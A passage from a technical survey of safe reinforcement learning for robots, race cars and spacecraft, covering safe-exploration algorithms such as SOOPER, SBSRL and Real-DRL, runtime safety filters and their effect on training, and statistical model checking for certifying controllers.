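SafeOpt treats each trial as a separate choice, but a moving machine's current action determines where it will be next. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) accounts for this in a rover exploring an unknown map. Like SafeOpt, the rover gradually expands a safe set, but it also makes sure it can always get back.

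Berkenkamp and colleagues apply safe-set growth to continuous motion. Their method starts with a policy that stabilises the system near a target, such as the upright position of a pendulum. It then grows the region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy reliably returns the system to the target. The method checks a region with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step. If it falls from every state in the region, even after allowing for errors in the model, the system cannot leave. In the experiments, the method trained a policy on a simulated pendulum without the pendulum ever falling down.

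Checking a whole region this way requires a grid of states, which soon becomes unmanageable as state variables are added. With seven variables and 100 grid points for each, the grid would have $10^{14}$ points.

### When the fallback takes over

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the map of safe states with a fallback policy. Its algorithm, SOOPER, let a real remote-controlled race car learn to drive around obstacles. The fallback takes a cautious route, and SOOPER trains a second policy to do better. At each step, SOOPER lets the new policy act only if the fallback could then take over and still finish the run within the cost limit.

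To make that judgement, SOOPER needs to predict how the car will respond. After each run, it fits a model to all the data so far. For every state $s$ and action $a$, the model gives a best prediction of the next state, $\mu_n(s,a)$, and an uncertainty, $\sigma_n(s,a)$. The set of plausible models in run $n$ is

$$\mathcal{F}_n=\{f:\;|f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\ \text{for all }s,a\},$$

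where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the margin. SOOPER also excludes any model that data from an earlier run had already ruled out.

Ideally, SOOPER would find the plausible model under which the fallback does worst and use the expected cost under that model. Searching through every plausible model is impractical, so it uses the best prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty at each step:

$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c_k+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

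Here the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the fallback drives from then on. Wendl and colleagues prove that, if $\lambda$ is large enough, this figure is at least as high as the worst-case cost.

At step $t$, the new policy proposes an action $a_t$, and the car carries it out only if

$$\underbrace{c_{<t}}_{\text{cost so far}}+\;\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d.$$

If the total reaches the limit $d$, the fallback takes over and keeps control for the rest of the run.

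The following invented example has a limit of 15 and ignores discounting.

| Moment | Cost so far | Predicted cost with fallback | Charge for uncertainty | Total | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the start | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | New policy |
| Speeding towards the first tyre | 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 | New policy |
| Just after brushing it | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | New policy |
| About to cut close to the second | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | Fallback |
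| Same moment, 20 runs later | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | New policy |

In the fourth row, the model's best prediction of the total cost is only 7. SOOPER switches to the fallback because the model has too little data on that manoeuvre, and the penalty of 9 for uncertainty pushes the total over the limit. Twenty runs later, the model has more data, the penalty has fallen to 3, and the new policy can continue. SOOPER now permits more manoeuvres, without having had to list the safe states.

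The switch comes in time because the car never carries out the action that failed the check. The fallback takes over in a state that the check on the previous action already accounted for. The first step has no previous check, so the fallback must be safe from the starting position.

### Practising in the learned model

A policy that kept triggering the switch would stay within the limit but would rarely beat the fallback. SOOPER therefore trains the new policy on imagined runs in the learned model, where a crash does no damage. An imagined run ends when the switch would occur on the track. The policy then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the fallback would have earned from there.

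Suppose the fallback would earn 40 points from the place where it took over. A policy that collects 10 points before triggering the switch scores 50, while one that gets past the tyres without triggering it might score 70. Training favours the second policy without a separate safety penalty, so SOOPER can use standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that cannot handle safety constraints.

SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states. The bonus helps it find routes with higher reward and learn about manoeuvres that the uncertainty penalty currently rules out. Even manoeuvres that earn little reward are worth learning about, because the best route may require them. BCOOLER also gave extra weight to uncertain actions, but only after checking them against its limits. SOOPER can reward uncertainty more freely during planning because it checks actions later, on the track.

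Wendl and colleagues tested the early endings by removing them. On a simulated race car and a task in which a cart has to swing up a pole, the policy kept incurring high costs without them. With early endings, the number of switches to the fallback fell as training went on.

Besides handling emergencies, the fallback can speed up learning. In another simulated task, a robot had to reach a smaller target than the one its fallback had trained on. SOOPER learned this task fastest when the new policy started as a copy of the fallback. When the new policy started from scratch, it had not converged after 200 runs, even with the same fallback available for safety. A hand-written fallback that only braked also kept the robot within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly.

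### What the theorems guarantee

Wendl and colleagues prove one theorem about safety and another about performance. Both need the set of plausible models to contain the real system with probability at least $1-\delta$, along with four assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent, have zero mean and follow a normal distribution.
- Small changes in state or action cause only limited changes in the next state, the reward and the cost, and the engineers know those limits.
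- The system's response is smooth enough for a Gaussian process to learn, with a known bound on its complexity.
- The fallback satisfies the cost limit under every initially plausible model. From every state, its expected future cost on the real system is also no higher than that of the best policy allowed by the limit.

Under these conditions, the safety theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the expected cost stays within $d$ in every run throughout learning, as Xu and colleagues' definition of safe exploration requires.

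The guarantee's probability, $1-\delta$, refers to whether the set of plausible models contains the real car, not to whether a run avoids a collision. The limit applies only to expected cost, so a single run may exceed it.

The theorem on performance concerns regret, the reward lost by not having driven with the best permitted policy from the start. Over $N$ runs, the total regret is

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi_n)\big)\le\mathcal{O}\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\big),$$

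where $\pi^*$ is the best permitted policy, $\bar\pi_n$ is the combination of new policy and fallback that actually drives, and $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the system from that amount of data. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average loss per run shrinks towards zero. Leaving $\Gamma$ aside, four times as many runs would halve the bound on that average. Earlier methods with similar safety guarantees often explored first and pursued reward afterwards, so their theorems covered only the final policy's performance.

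The second half of the fourth assumption matters for this result. If the fallback were more dangerous than the best policy on part of the track, SOOPER might keep interrupting the best policy there, no matter how accurate its model became.

### From simulated tasks to the real car

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and primal-dual training on five tasks, including a walking humanoid and a version of the race car. Like SOOPER, SAILR switches to a backup policy when an action looks too risky. CRPO improves the reward while the policy is within the cost limit and reduces the cost when it is not. Primal-dual training penalizes cost in the objective and adjusts the weight of the penalty as learning proceeds. Neither of these last two methods guarantees safety during learning. All four methods started from the same policy, trained under altered physics to imitate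 a sim-to-real gap. For the race car, the training model left out the interaction between tyres and ground.

SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and on each one it matched or beat the reward of every other method that also stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues trained these fallbacks with SPiDR, a method that makes simulator training more cautious, so the tests show how SOOPER performs with a good fallback but not with an unsafe one.

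The theorem assumes that noise is normally distributed and simply added to the car's motion. Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER with noise that met neither condition, by adding random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1. SOOPER still met the limit on every task. The fallbacks were trained without such errors but were evidently cautious enough to handle them.

On the real track, the car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller sent commands 60 times a second, and delays in the motors and the motion-capture cameras made the car harder to predict. The fallback was trained in a simulator based on the car's physics. Across five runs with different random seeds, SOOPER earned roughly twice the fallback's reward and met the cost constraint throughout learning.

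The car received reward for getting closer to the goal and a bonus for each step spent near it, minus penalties for large or jerky commands. A car that arrived sooner could collect more of the bonus, so doubling the reward does not mean the car drove twice as fast.

The car could touch a tyre and still meet the constraint. Each step inside a tyre's radius had a safety cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so the cost of contact was four times as high at 2 m/s as at 1 m/s. Each step outside the arena had a cost of 1. A later trial on the same kind of car, described in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the cost limit at 15 to allow minor contact while penalising hard collisions.

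### The fallback's first drive

The safety proof assumes that the fallback is already safe on the real car, which is itself a claim about safe deployment. SOOPER can protect the car while learning a better policy, but someone must first show that the fallback is safe.

Wendl and colleagues describe two ways to get such a fallback policy. The first is to train it in a simulator against every system within a stated distance of the simulated one. The resulting assurance holds only if the real system is within that distance, so the engineers must already know how large the sim-to-real gap could be. The second is to train it offline on logged data. In a second trial on the car, the team did this with 25,000 recorded steps, less than ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on the fallback while meeting the constraint. But the recorded steps came from the simulator-trained policy driving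 the real car, so the team had not avoided a risky first drive.

The theorems also assume an idealised version of the algorithm. On the car, SOOPER measured uncertainty by how much its neural networks disagreed, as BCOOLER did. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice, but if the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the penalty for uncertainty will be too small.

The size of the charge is another gap between theory and practice. The theorem sets

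$$\lambda=\bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

where $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances, and $\bar{C}$ is a constant that depends partly on the largest possible cost per step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and seven state variables, the terms in $\gamma$ and $d_S$ alone multiply to about 360. So large a charge might keep the fallback in control for most of every run. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues varied the charge as an adjustable setting. On the cart-and-pole task, higher values kept costs within the limit more consistently, while lower values gave more reward.

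When learning ends, SOOPER returns the new policy, but the safety theorem covers that policy only when it runs together with the switch and the fallback. The car switched to the fallback less often as training went on, which suggests that the policy had learned to manage without it. Even so, removing the switch to simplify the car's software would void the guarantee. The guarantee would also no longer hold if the track surface changed so much that the car's dynamics fell outside the set of plausible models.

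The race car only partly supports the claim by Curcio and colleagues that the training method determines which safety aim comes first. Online learning on the car did require more rigorous safe exploration than BCOOLER had used. But the car had first been trained in a simulator, so its engineers had to address safe deployment before safe exploration could begin.

### What other methods must know in advance

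The SBSRL algorithm, from *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, does not need a fallback policy to take over on the track. It samples several models of the system and looks for a policy that meets the cost limit, with a margin, on all of them. If at least one sample is close enough to the real system, the policy is safe on the real system too. SBSRL still needs a prior model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy must be safe for every system within that bound. SBSRL has to find such a policy by optimisation, whereas SOOPER starts with one.

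SBSRL also requires each run to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, whereas SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty. That bonus has to be tuned, and a poor choice can cause too much or too little exploration. SBSRL's requirement changes nothing if the policy with the highest reward already meets it. Once no safe policy can meet it, the algorithm stops exploring.

The number of samples is where SBSRL's theory and practice diverge. To have at least one sufficiently close sample with probability $1-\delta$, it needs

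$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-\exp[-d_S(\tfrac12B^2+\phi)]\big)},$$

where $B$ bounds the prior model's error and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. Take seven state variables, a 5% chance of failure and, generously, $\phi=0$. With $B=1$, about 100 samples are enough, but with $B=2$ the number rises to 3.6 million. A vaguer prior model quickly becomes very expensive.

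On the race car, SBSRL used only five neural networks, and according to the paper, the theorems do not cover this version. It began with 25,000 steps recorded under a safe but mediocre policy, so it too depended on earlier safe driving. Over 75 runs with each of three random seeds, SBSRL improved the reward and stayed within the cost limit. A version that enforced the limit on the average of the networks' cost estimates, rather than on each network's estimate, had higher costs.

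*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) pairs a learning policy, called the student, with a controller based on a physical model of the machine, called the teacher. Engineers specify a safe range for quantities such as a walking robot's height and speed, and a smaller range inside it. The student acts freely within the smaller range. When the robot reaches the edge of that range, the teacher takes over, steers the robot back inside and returns control to the student. If height may vary by 10 cm, for instance, the teacher might step in at 7 cm, which leaves a buffer for delays in the computer and motors.

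The student also learns from the teacher's recoveries. The algorithm includes more of them in each batch of training data as the robot gets closer to the limits of the safe range. This addresses a weakness of learning from skilled demonstrations, which seldom show how to recover from a dangerous situation.

Real-DRL's guarantee covers the robot's state at every moment, so it is stricter than SOOPER's limit on average cost. But it requires that engineers can describe safety as ranges of measured quantities and that the error in the physical model stays within a known bound. The controller recomputes the model from the latest sensor readings each time the teacher takes over, which should help keep that error small.

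Mao and colleagues tested Real-DRL on a real four-legged robot. A policy trained in simulation, with randomised friction and delays, failed to keep the robot within its safe range. The test was demanding because the real robot had to walk at 0.35 m/s after training at 0.6 m/s. Real-DRL kept the robot safe while it learned, and after 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the student could walk safely with the teacher switched off. The complete system also coped with kicks, pushes and a load of about 4 lb (1.8 kg) dropped on the robot's back. These results come from demonstrations rather than many repeated trials, so they cannot establish a failure rate.

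Learning also improved performance. On simulated rough ground with icy patches, Real-DRL completed the course in 45.3 seconds, compared with 55.5 for the teacher alone. Four other methods fell or hit an obstacle.

| Method | Knowledge needed before learning | What the theory limits | Test on a real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | A fallback that is safe under every plausible model | Expected cost per run | Race car, five seeds |
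| SBSRL | A prior model with bounded error, and the existence of a policy safe despite that error | Expected cost per run | Race car, three seeds |
| Real-DRL | Safe ranges and a physical model with bounded error | The state at every step | Four-legged robot |

Sensors can supply some of the missing knowledge during learning. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), the learner can recognise unsafe states within a fixed number of steps of its position, much as a robot's sensors detect nearby obstacles. Before each action, it estimates the risk of soon entering one of those states and how confident it can be in that estimate. It needs no map of distant dangers, but it still has to learn how its actions move it. Its early estimates depend heavily on its initial beliefs.

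The choice between these methods depends largely on what engineers can establish about the machine beforehand. If a legged robot's mechanics are well understood, a bound on the physical model's error may be easier to justify than a claim about a neural network. A slow fallback with a large safety margin may be more convincing for a car whose grip changes from corner to corner.

Any of these assumptions could be wrong in practice. As a partial check, Real-DRL estimates the error in its physical model while the robot is running and adds a correction if the error exceeds the assumed bound. SOOPER's algorithm has no such check on its fallback, so a bad fallback might go unnoticed until it causes a collision.

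## Safety filters used in training, at deployment, or both

A safety filter, also called a shield or runtime assurance, checks each action before the machine carries it out. Examples include SOOPER's switch to its fallback and the Safety Cage around a satellite's learned controller. Engineers can run a filter during training, after training or both, and the choice affects what the policy learns.

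Researchers have compared these options on simulated tasks, mainly balancing a pendulum upright, holding a small quadrotor drone steady and docking one spacecraft with another. Simulation let them train hundreds of policies and change one feature at a time.

### How a filter checks an action

A system can reach a state where violating a safety limit is unavoidable before it has violated one. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, so braking cannot prevent a collision with a wall 10 metres away. A filter that checked only for contact with the wall would act too late. The filter must instead keep the car within a smaller set of states, chosen so that from each state some action keeps the car in the set. Control engineers call this a control invariant set.

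*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) represents the check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$, which is 1 if the filter can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and 0 if it can't. In the paper's experiments, the filter computed every state the action could lead to at the next step, allowing for any disturbance up to a stated size, and approved the action only if all those states lay in the invariant set. Such a check may reject some safe actions, but it must never approve an unsafe one.

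If the machine starts inside the set, at least one action passes the check. Taking that action keeps the machine inside the set, where at least one action again passes, so the machine can stay safe for the whole run.

Finding the set is much harder. One established method becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables, and a drone that can move only in a vertical plane already has six. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explicit filters from implicit ones. An explicit filter stores a formula for the set, which engineers must find beforehand. An implicit filter instead simulates a backup controller to check whether it could still keep the machine safe.

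The pendulum filter was implicit. It had to keep the pendulum within 1 radian (about 57°) of upright. The filter simulated the proposed action for one step of 0.05 seconds, then up to 100 further steps under the backup controller. If the pendulum left the permitted range at any point in the simulation, the backup controller took over.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −30 to 30, the filter can verify only those from −10 to 10, and the policy proposes 15.

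A filter that uses replacement discards the command of 15 and sends a safe command that need not be close to it, such as one chosen at random between −10 and 10 or one from a backup controller. A filter that uses projection sends the nearest safe command, which is 10.

Masking prevents the policy from choosing unsafe actions. If the policy would climb with probability 0.3, hover with probability 0.2 and dive with probability 0.5, and diving is unsafe, masking removes the dive and scales the other two up to 0.6 and 0.4. BCOOLER similarly discarded candidate settings before choosing among the rest. For a continuous range of commands, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the whole range to fit within the safe part. If this divides every command by three, 15 becomes 5, and 6 becomes 2 even though it was already safe.

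### A correction that needs only arithmetic

Projection usually means solving an optimisation problem at every step. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, found a case simple enough to solve by hand. They assume that the next value of a safety reading, such as a temperature, depends linearly on the action:

$$\bar c(s')\approx \bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a.$$

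Here $\bar c(s)$ is the present reading and $g(s)$ shows how strongly each part of the action affects it. A neural network supplies $g(s)$, so the effect of an action can differ from state to state. If the policy proposes $\mu$ and the limit is $C$, the filter must solve

$$\min_a\;\tfrac12\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c(s)+g^{\top}a\le C.$$

If $\mu$ meets the limit, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest safe action lies exactly on the limit. Changing the action at right angles to $g$ has no effect on the reading, so the shortest correction runs along $g$ and has the form $a^*=\mu-\lambda g$. Putting this into $\bar c(s)+g^{\top}a^*=C$ gives

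$$\lambda=\frac{\bar c(s)+g^{\top}\mu-C}{g^{\top}g}.$$

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. When it is negative, the filter sets $\lambda$ to zero.

As an invented example, take a server room at 26°C with a limit of 27°C. The action has two parts, how far to slow the fans and how far to close a water valve, and $g=(0.3,\,0.4)$. The policy proposes $(4,\,2)$, which would raise the temperature by $1.2+0.8=2$ degrees, to 28°C. The excess is 1 and $g^{\top}g=0.25$, so $\lambda=4$. The corrected action is

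$$a^*=(4,\,2)-4\,(0.3,\,0.4)=(2.8,\,0.4),$$

which raises the temperature by $0.84+0.16=1$ degree, exactly to the limit. The filter changes the valve more than the fans because the valve has more effect on the temperature.

With several limits, the method computes a $\lambda$ for each and corrects only for the limit with the largest $\lambda$. This is right if at most one limit needs a correction at a time, as when an object moves among obstacles and only the nearest matters. If two limits need correction at once, correcting for one can leave the other broken. The method also looks only one step ahead, so Dalal and colleagues set their limits slightly inside the real ones to leave room for inertia.

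On simulated tasks, they report that a standard learning algorithm with this filter broke no constraint during training and learned faster than without it. But the filter had first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and an episode ended early if the actions broke a constraint. On a real plant, engineers would need existing logs varied enough to teach the network what each control does. BCOOLER's team found logs from the old rules a poor guide. Krasowski and colleagues place this method among those that identify safe actions with some probability, so the filter may occasionally allow an unsafe action.

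### Comparing the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking with the same invariant set on a pendulum and on a quadrotor that had to hover in a vertical plane despite small random pushes. They used five versions of standard learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each. No filtered policy broke a safety limit during or after training. Without a filter, three of the five algorithms produced trained quadrotor policies with violation rates of 94–96%, while another produced policies with no violations.

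On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Projection did worse partly because it puts the drone at the edge of the safe set, where fewer actions will be safe at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, there can be almost no safe actions left. Small rounding errors also sometimes made the optimisation problem unsolvable, so projection needed its own backup. Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor, because it could only use box-shaped safe ranges centred on the full range of commands.

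The team also tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward each time the filter intervened. Averaged over the five algorithms, this gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and the filtered policies outscored the unfiltered ones. However, results differed widely between algorithms. For four of them, the table gives the share of steps on which the filter intervened after the quadrotor policies had finished training. Replacement here means handing over to a backup controller.

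| Algorithm | Replacement, no penalty | Replacement, penalty | Projection, no penalty | Projection, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed list of actions | 41% | 1% | 46% | 2% |
| PPO, continuous actions | 27% | 8% | 47% | 44% |
| SAC | 17% | 4% | 52% | 49% |
| TD3 | 5% | 5% | 26% | 26% |

With continuous actions, the penalty hardly affected projection. Those policies still relied on the filter for between a quarter and half of their steps.

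Training also depends on whether the algorithm records the policy's proposed action or the executed action after the filter intervenes. Recording the executed action can harm PPO, which assumes that its data came from the current policy. With continuous PPO and random replacement, the finished policy needed the filter on 86% of steps when training recorded executed actions and on 23% when it recorded proposed actions.

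### Guarding only the finished policy, or training inside the guard

All of these filters rely on a model of the machine, and a proof about the model applies to the machine only if the model describes it accurately. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) illustrates this with a proof that a bouncing ball never rises above the height it fell from, which does not show that a car is safe because the model describes a ball.

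Platzer's ModelPlex generates runtime monitors from a safety proof. One monitor checks whether the proof allows the controller's decision, and substitutes a safe fallback if it does not. Another compares the machine's measured motion with the model. In the bouncing-ball example, the proof assumes that a bounce loses no energy. A ball dropped from 1 metre lands at about 4.4 m/s, so under the model it must leave the ground at the same speed. If a real ball leaves at 3.5 m/s, the monitor raises an alarm because the proof no longer describes the ball, even though the ball is in no danger of rising too high.

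The monitors' formulas use exact real numbers, which a robot's onboard computer cannot handle. The tool VeriPhy turns the formulas into machine code through a chain of proofs, so that rounding doesn't invalidate the result.

Because the monitors treat the controller as a black box, engineers could train the policy without them and add them only at deployment. Krasowski and colleagues list a 2021 shield by Bastani as a deployment-only method. The policy can then explore freely during training and learn from simulated crashes. But because the policy was trained without the filter, the filter may interrupt it often.

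Fulton and Platzer (2018) instead apply the monitors from the start of training, an approach called justified speculative control. The decision monitor restricts exploration to actions that have been proved safe under the model, while the model monitor checks whether each observed movement fits the model. They tested the approach on a cruise control task in which a car must keep its distance from the one ahead. The safety guarantee holds if the model is correct. A 2019 extension starts with several candidate models and requires at least one of them to be correct at all times. Platzer describes this later work as steering the system back towards safety when it leaves the conditions that the model describes well.

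Using a safety filter during training can make it feasible to train on a real machine. But the filter blocks unsafe actions before they are executed, so the learner never observes their consequences and might finish training without having learned to act safely on its own.

### What happens when the filter comes off

To test whether policies come to depend on a safety filter, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training method. They ran each finished policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off, and counted a policy as dependent if its performance fell sharply without the filter.

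They had another reason to run such a large experiment. When they reran published comparisons from the original code, they found that the safe methods often had an easier version of the problem, such as a narrower range of starting positions. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft gets closer. The next table shows the results for PPO in two dimensions with an implicit filter that hands control to a backup controller.

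| Training method | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Filter, corrected actions recorded | 2% | 0% | 90 |

The on-off test used by Hamilton and colleagues cannot, on its own, distinguish dependence on a filter from failure to learn the speed limit. In the third row, success drops from 92% to 34% when the filter is removed, which looks like dependence. But the first row shows a similar drop for policies that had never trained with a filter, and Hamilton and colleagues say that only a policy trained with a filter can become dependent on it. Neither group had any reason to keep to the speed limit, because training did not penalize them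 for exceeding it.

The second row also includes a test of the deployment-only approach. Adding the filter to a trained policy that had learned from its own violations changed little, and the filter intervened less than once per run on average. Across all the experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that letting a policy learn from its own violations was consistently among the best training methods. They recommend training with the filter and a penalty for interventions only when exploration has to be safe. For a policy that trains in a simulator, it may therefore be better to allow crashes during training, penalize them, and add the filter afterwards.

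Many policies trained with a filter did not come to depend on it. On the pendulum, PPO policies trained with a filter balanced just as well without it, unless training had recorded the corrected actions. In that case, they lasted the full 200 steps with the filter and only about 65 without it. In three-dimensional docking, policies trained with the same kind of filter and a penalty docked on 89% of runs with the filter and 92% without it. Under otherwise identical settings, some random seeds produced dependent policies and others did not.

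Of the filter types tested, Hamilton and colleagues got the best results from an explicit filter that hands over to a backup controller. In two-dimensional docking, policies trained with this filter and a penalty docked in 88% of runs with the filter on and 89% with it off. They committed about one violation per run when it was off. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this filter allows more exploration because it intervenes only at the last moment, whereas projection keeps nudging the craft away from the boundary.

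Another possible explanation is that policies learned from the reward deduction for speeding, which is larger than the one for interventions. With this explicit filter running, policies trained without a penalty averaged 242 interventions per run and a total reward of about −22.5. At 0.001 per intervention, the interventions account for only about 0.24 of that loss. Most of it must have come from the deduction of at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit, so the filter apparently let the craft exceed the limit before correcting it. If the same thing happened in training, policies would have received the larger deduction there too, and the filter that worked best for training was also letting some violations through.

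Hamilton and colleagues conclude that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a filter, but also becomes dependent on the filter more often. The evidence on SAC is thin, because SAC docked in at most about 11% of runs in any version of the task. The designers of the docking tasks had also chosen the reward values with PPO in mind.

Some engineers want a policy to rely on its filter. The controllers in *Learning When to Act* (2026) choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, since longer waits reduce communication. Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor. The quadrotor also strayed about three times as far from its target, by one measure. A policy can wait longer when a filter is there to catch its mistakes. But because the experiment removed the filter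 and the penalty together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

### When different proposals lead to the same action

Part of the difficulty with projection comes from what Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call action aliasing. In the server-room example, the filter corrected the proposal $(4,\,2)$ to $(2.8,\,0.4)$. The proposal $(7,\,6)$ is far worse, since it would heat the room to 30.5°C. But the excess is now 3.5, so $\lambda=14$, and the corrected action is

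$$(7,\,6)-14\,(0.3,\,0.4)=(2.8,\,0.4).$$

If the filter replaces two proposed actions with the same safe one, the room responds identically and the policy receives the same reward. Because the reward does not favour the milder proposal, the policy may drift towards extreme proposals that would be disastrous without the filter.

The filter's effect on learning depends on where engineers place it. They can treat it as part of the environment, so that it corrects the policy's actions without any change to the learning algorithm. Or they can make it the last layer of the policy network and backpropagate through it during training.

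With the second arrangement, the algorithm asks how a small change in the proposal would alter the corrected action. For a linear limit with fixed $g$, the answer is the matrix

$$J=I-\frac{gg^{\top}}{g^{\top}g}.$$

Since $Jg = 0$, changing the proposed action along $g$, the direction back towards safety, does not change the corrected action. The training signal in that direction is therefore zero. When the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm learns about this only indirectly, through the critic, a second network that estimates future reward.

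Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same whether the filter is inside or outside the policy. The choice still affects how well a policy learns. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was inside the policy, but with a suitable extra penalty, this arrangement matched or beat the improved version of the other across a range of tasks. Placing the filter inside the policy also takes more computation. Their theory assumes that the set of safe actions is convex and doesn't cover algorithms such as PPO and SAC, which modify the basic learning rule.

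The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. In the example, the filter moves $(4,\,2)$ by 2 units and $(7,\,6)$ by 7, so the second proposal receives a larger penalty, whereas a fixed penalty would be the same for both. This may be why the fixed penalty used by Krasowski and colleagues did so little for projection with continuous actions. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often outperformed fixed ones, and a 2025 study by Bejarano and colleagues that confirmed the result on real quadrotors.

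### What the guarantee covers

A filter with a valid proof protects the machine whichever policy is running, from the first one in training to the finished one. A single proof can therefore satisfy both Xu and colleagues' definition of safe exploration and Curcio and colleagues' requirement for evidence before deployment. Engineers can complete that proof before training begins. The training method then no longer determines which safety aim comes first, because the hard work is in justifying the filter and its model.

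The proof covers the policy and filter together and does not apply to the policy alone. In the docking experiments, the policy without the filter averaged from about 1 to 148 violations per run, depending on how it had been trained. An operator who wants to remove the filter needs separate evidence that the policy is safe without it.

The filter's model can be much simpler than a full simulator, provided that its allowance for disturbances covers everything the real machine might do. A larger allowance makes this coverage easier to justify but rules out more actions. Krasowski and colleagues remark that too large an allowance could leave an automated car parked at the roadside forever. The filter also needs an estimate of the machine's state that is accurate to within a stated error. For a car that relies on cameras, engineers would have to verify the vision software as well.

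Even then, the filter enforces only the limits that engineers gave it. In the docking task, it limits speed to 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance from the target, or about 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. Any speed above 0.2 m/s within 20 metres counts as a crash, so a spacecraft could obey the filter throughout its approach and still be counted as crashing.

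## Simulated robots whose controllers are certified before use

Instead of relying on a safety filter, engineers can test the policy alone in a simulator until they have statistical evidence that it rarely fails. SMC-ES, a method from Curcio and colleagues, makes this test part of training. They tried it on simulated robots, including a two-legged humanoid, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged hopper. Because these robots exist only in software, SMC-ES lets them fall during training and uses the falls to improve the policy.

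The testing half of the method is statistical model checking. Model checking determines whether a model of a system meets a formal requirement. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes two ways to do this for systems that involve chance. One computes the probability of meeting the requirement numerically. The other simulates a limited number of runs and applies a statistical test to the results. The statistical method needs only a simulator, so it can handle a neural network that controls a humanoid, where an exhaustive proof would have to cover far too many states, though it has a small chance of giving the wrong answer.

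Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025) had already alternated optimisation with this kind of test in *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees*. Their method found certified designs for an industrial model with 1,276 equations and 152 continuous state variables within a few hours on an ordinary workstation. SMC-ES extends the idea from designs with a few adjustable parameters to neural networks.

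### Training on the failures that testing finds

SMC-ES works as follows:

1. It samples scenarios from the simulator and keeps a small, representative set.
2. It optimises the policy on that set until the policy breaks no constraint in any of the stored scenarios, and notes the lowest total reward that the policy earns there.
3. It tests the policy on fresh random scenarios. A run counts as a failure if the policy breaks a constraint or earns less than the noted reward, minus a small tolerance.
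4. If the test finds failures, SMC-ES adds those scenarios to the set and goes back to step 2. If it finds none, SMC-ES returns the policy with a certificate.

Suppose the warehouse drone trains on 50 stored flights until it completes them all. In the test, it then crashes three times, each time with a gust from the left just before landing. The drone trains again with those three flights added, making 53, and in the next test it crashes once, with a heavy payload. After training on all 54 flights, it passes the test.

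The test has to use fresh scenarios because the policy has been trained to succeed on the stored ones. The loop is not guaranteed to end. For general nonlinear systems, no algorithm can always decide whether a policy that satisfies every constraint exists. Curcio and colleagues therefore stop the search after a set amount of computing time.

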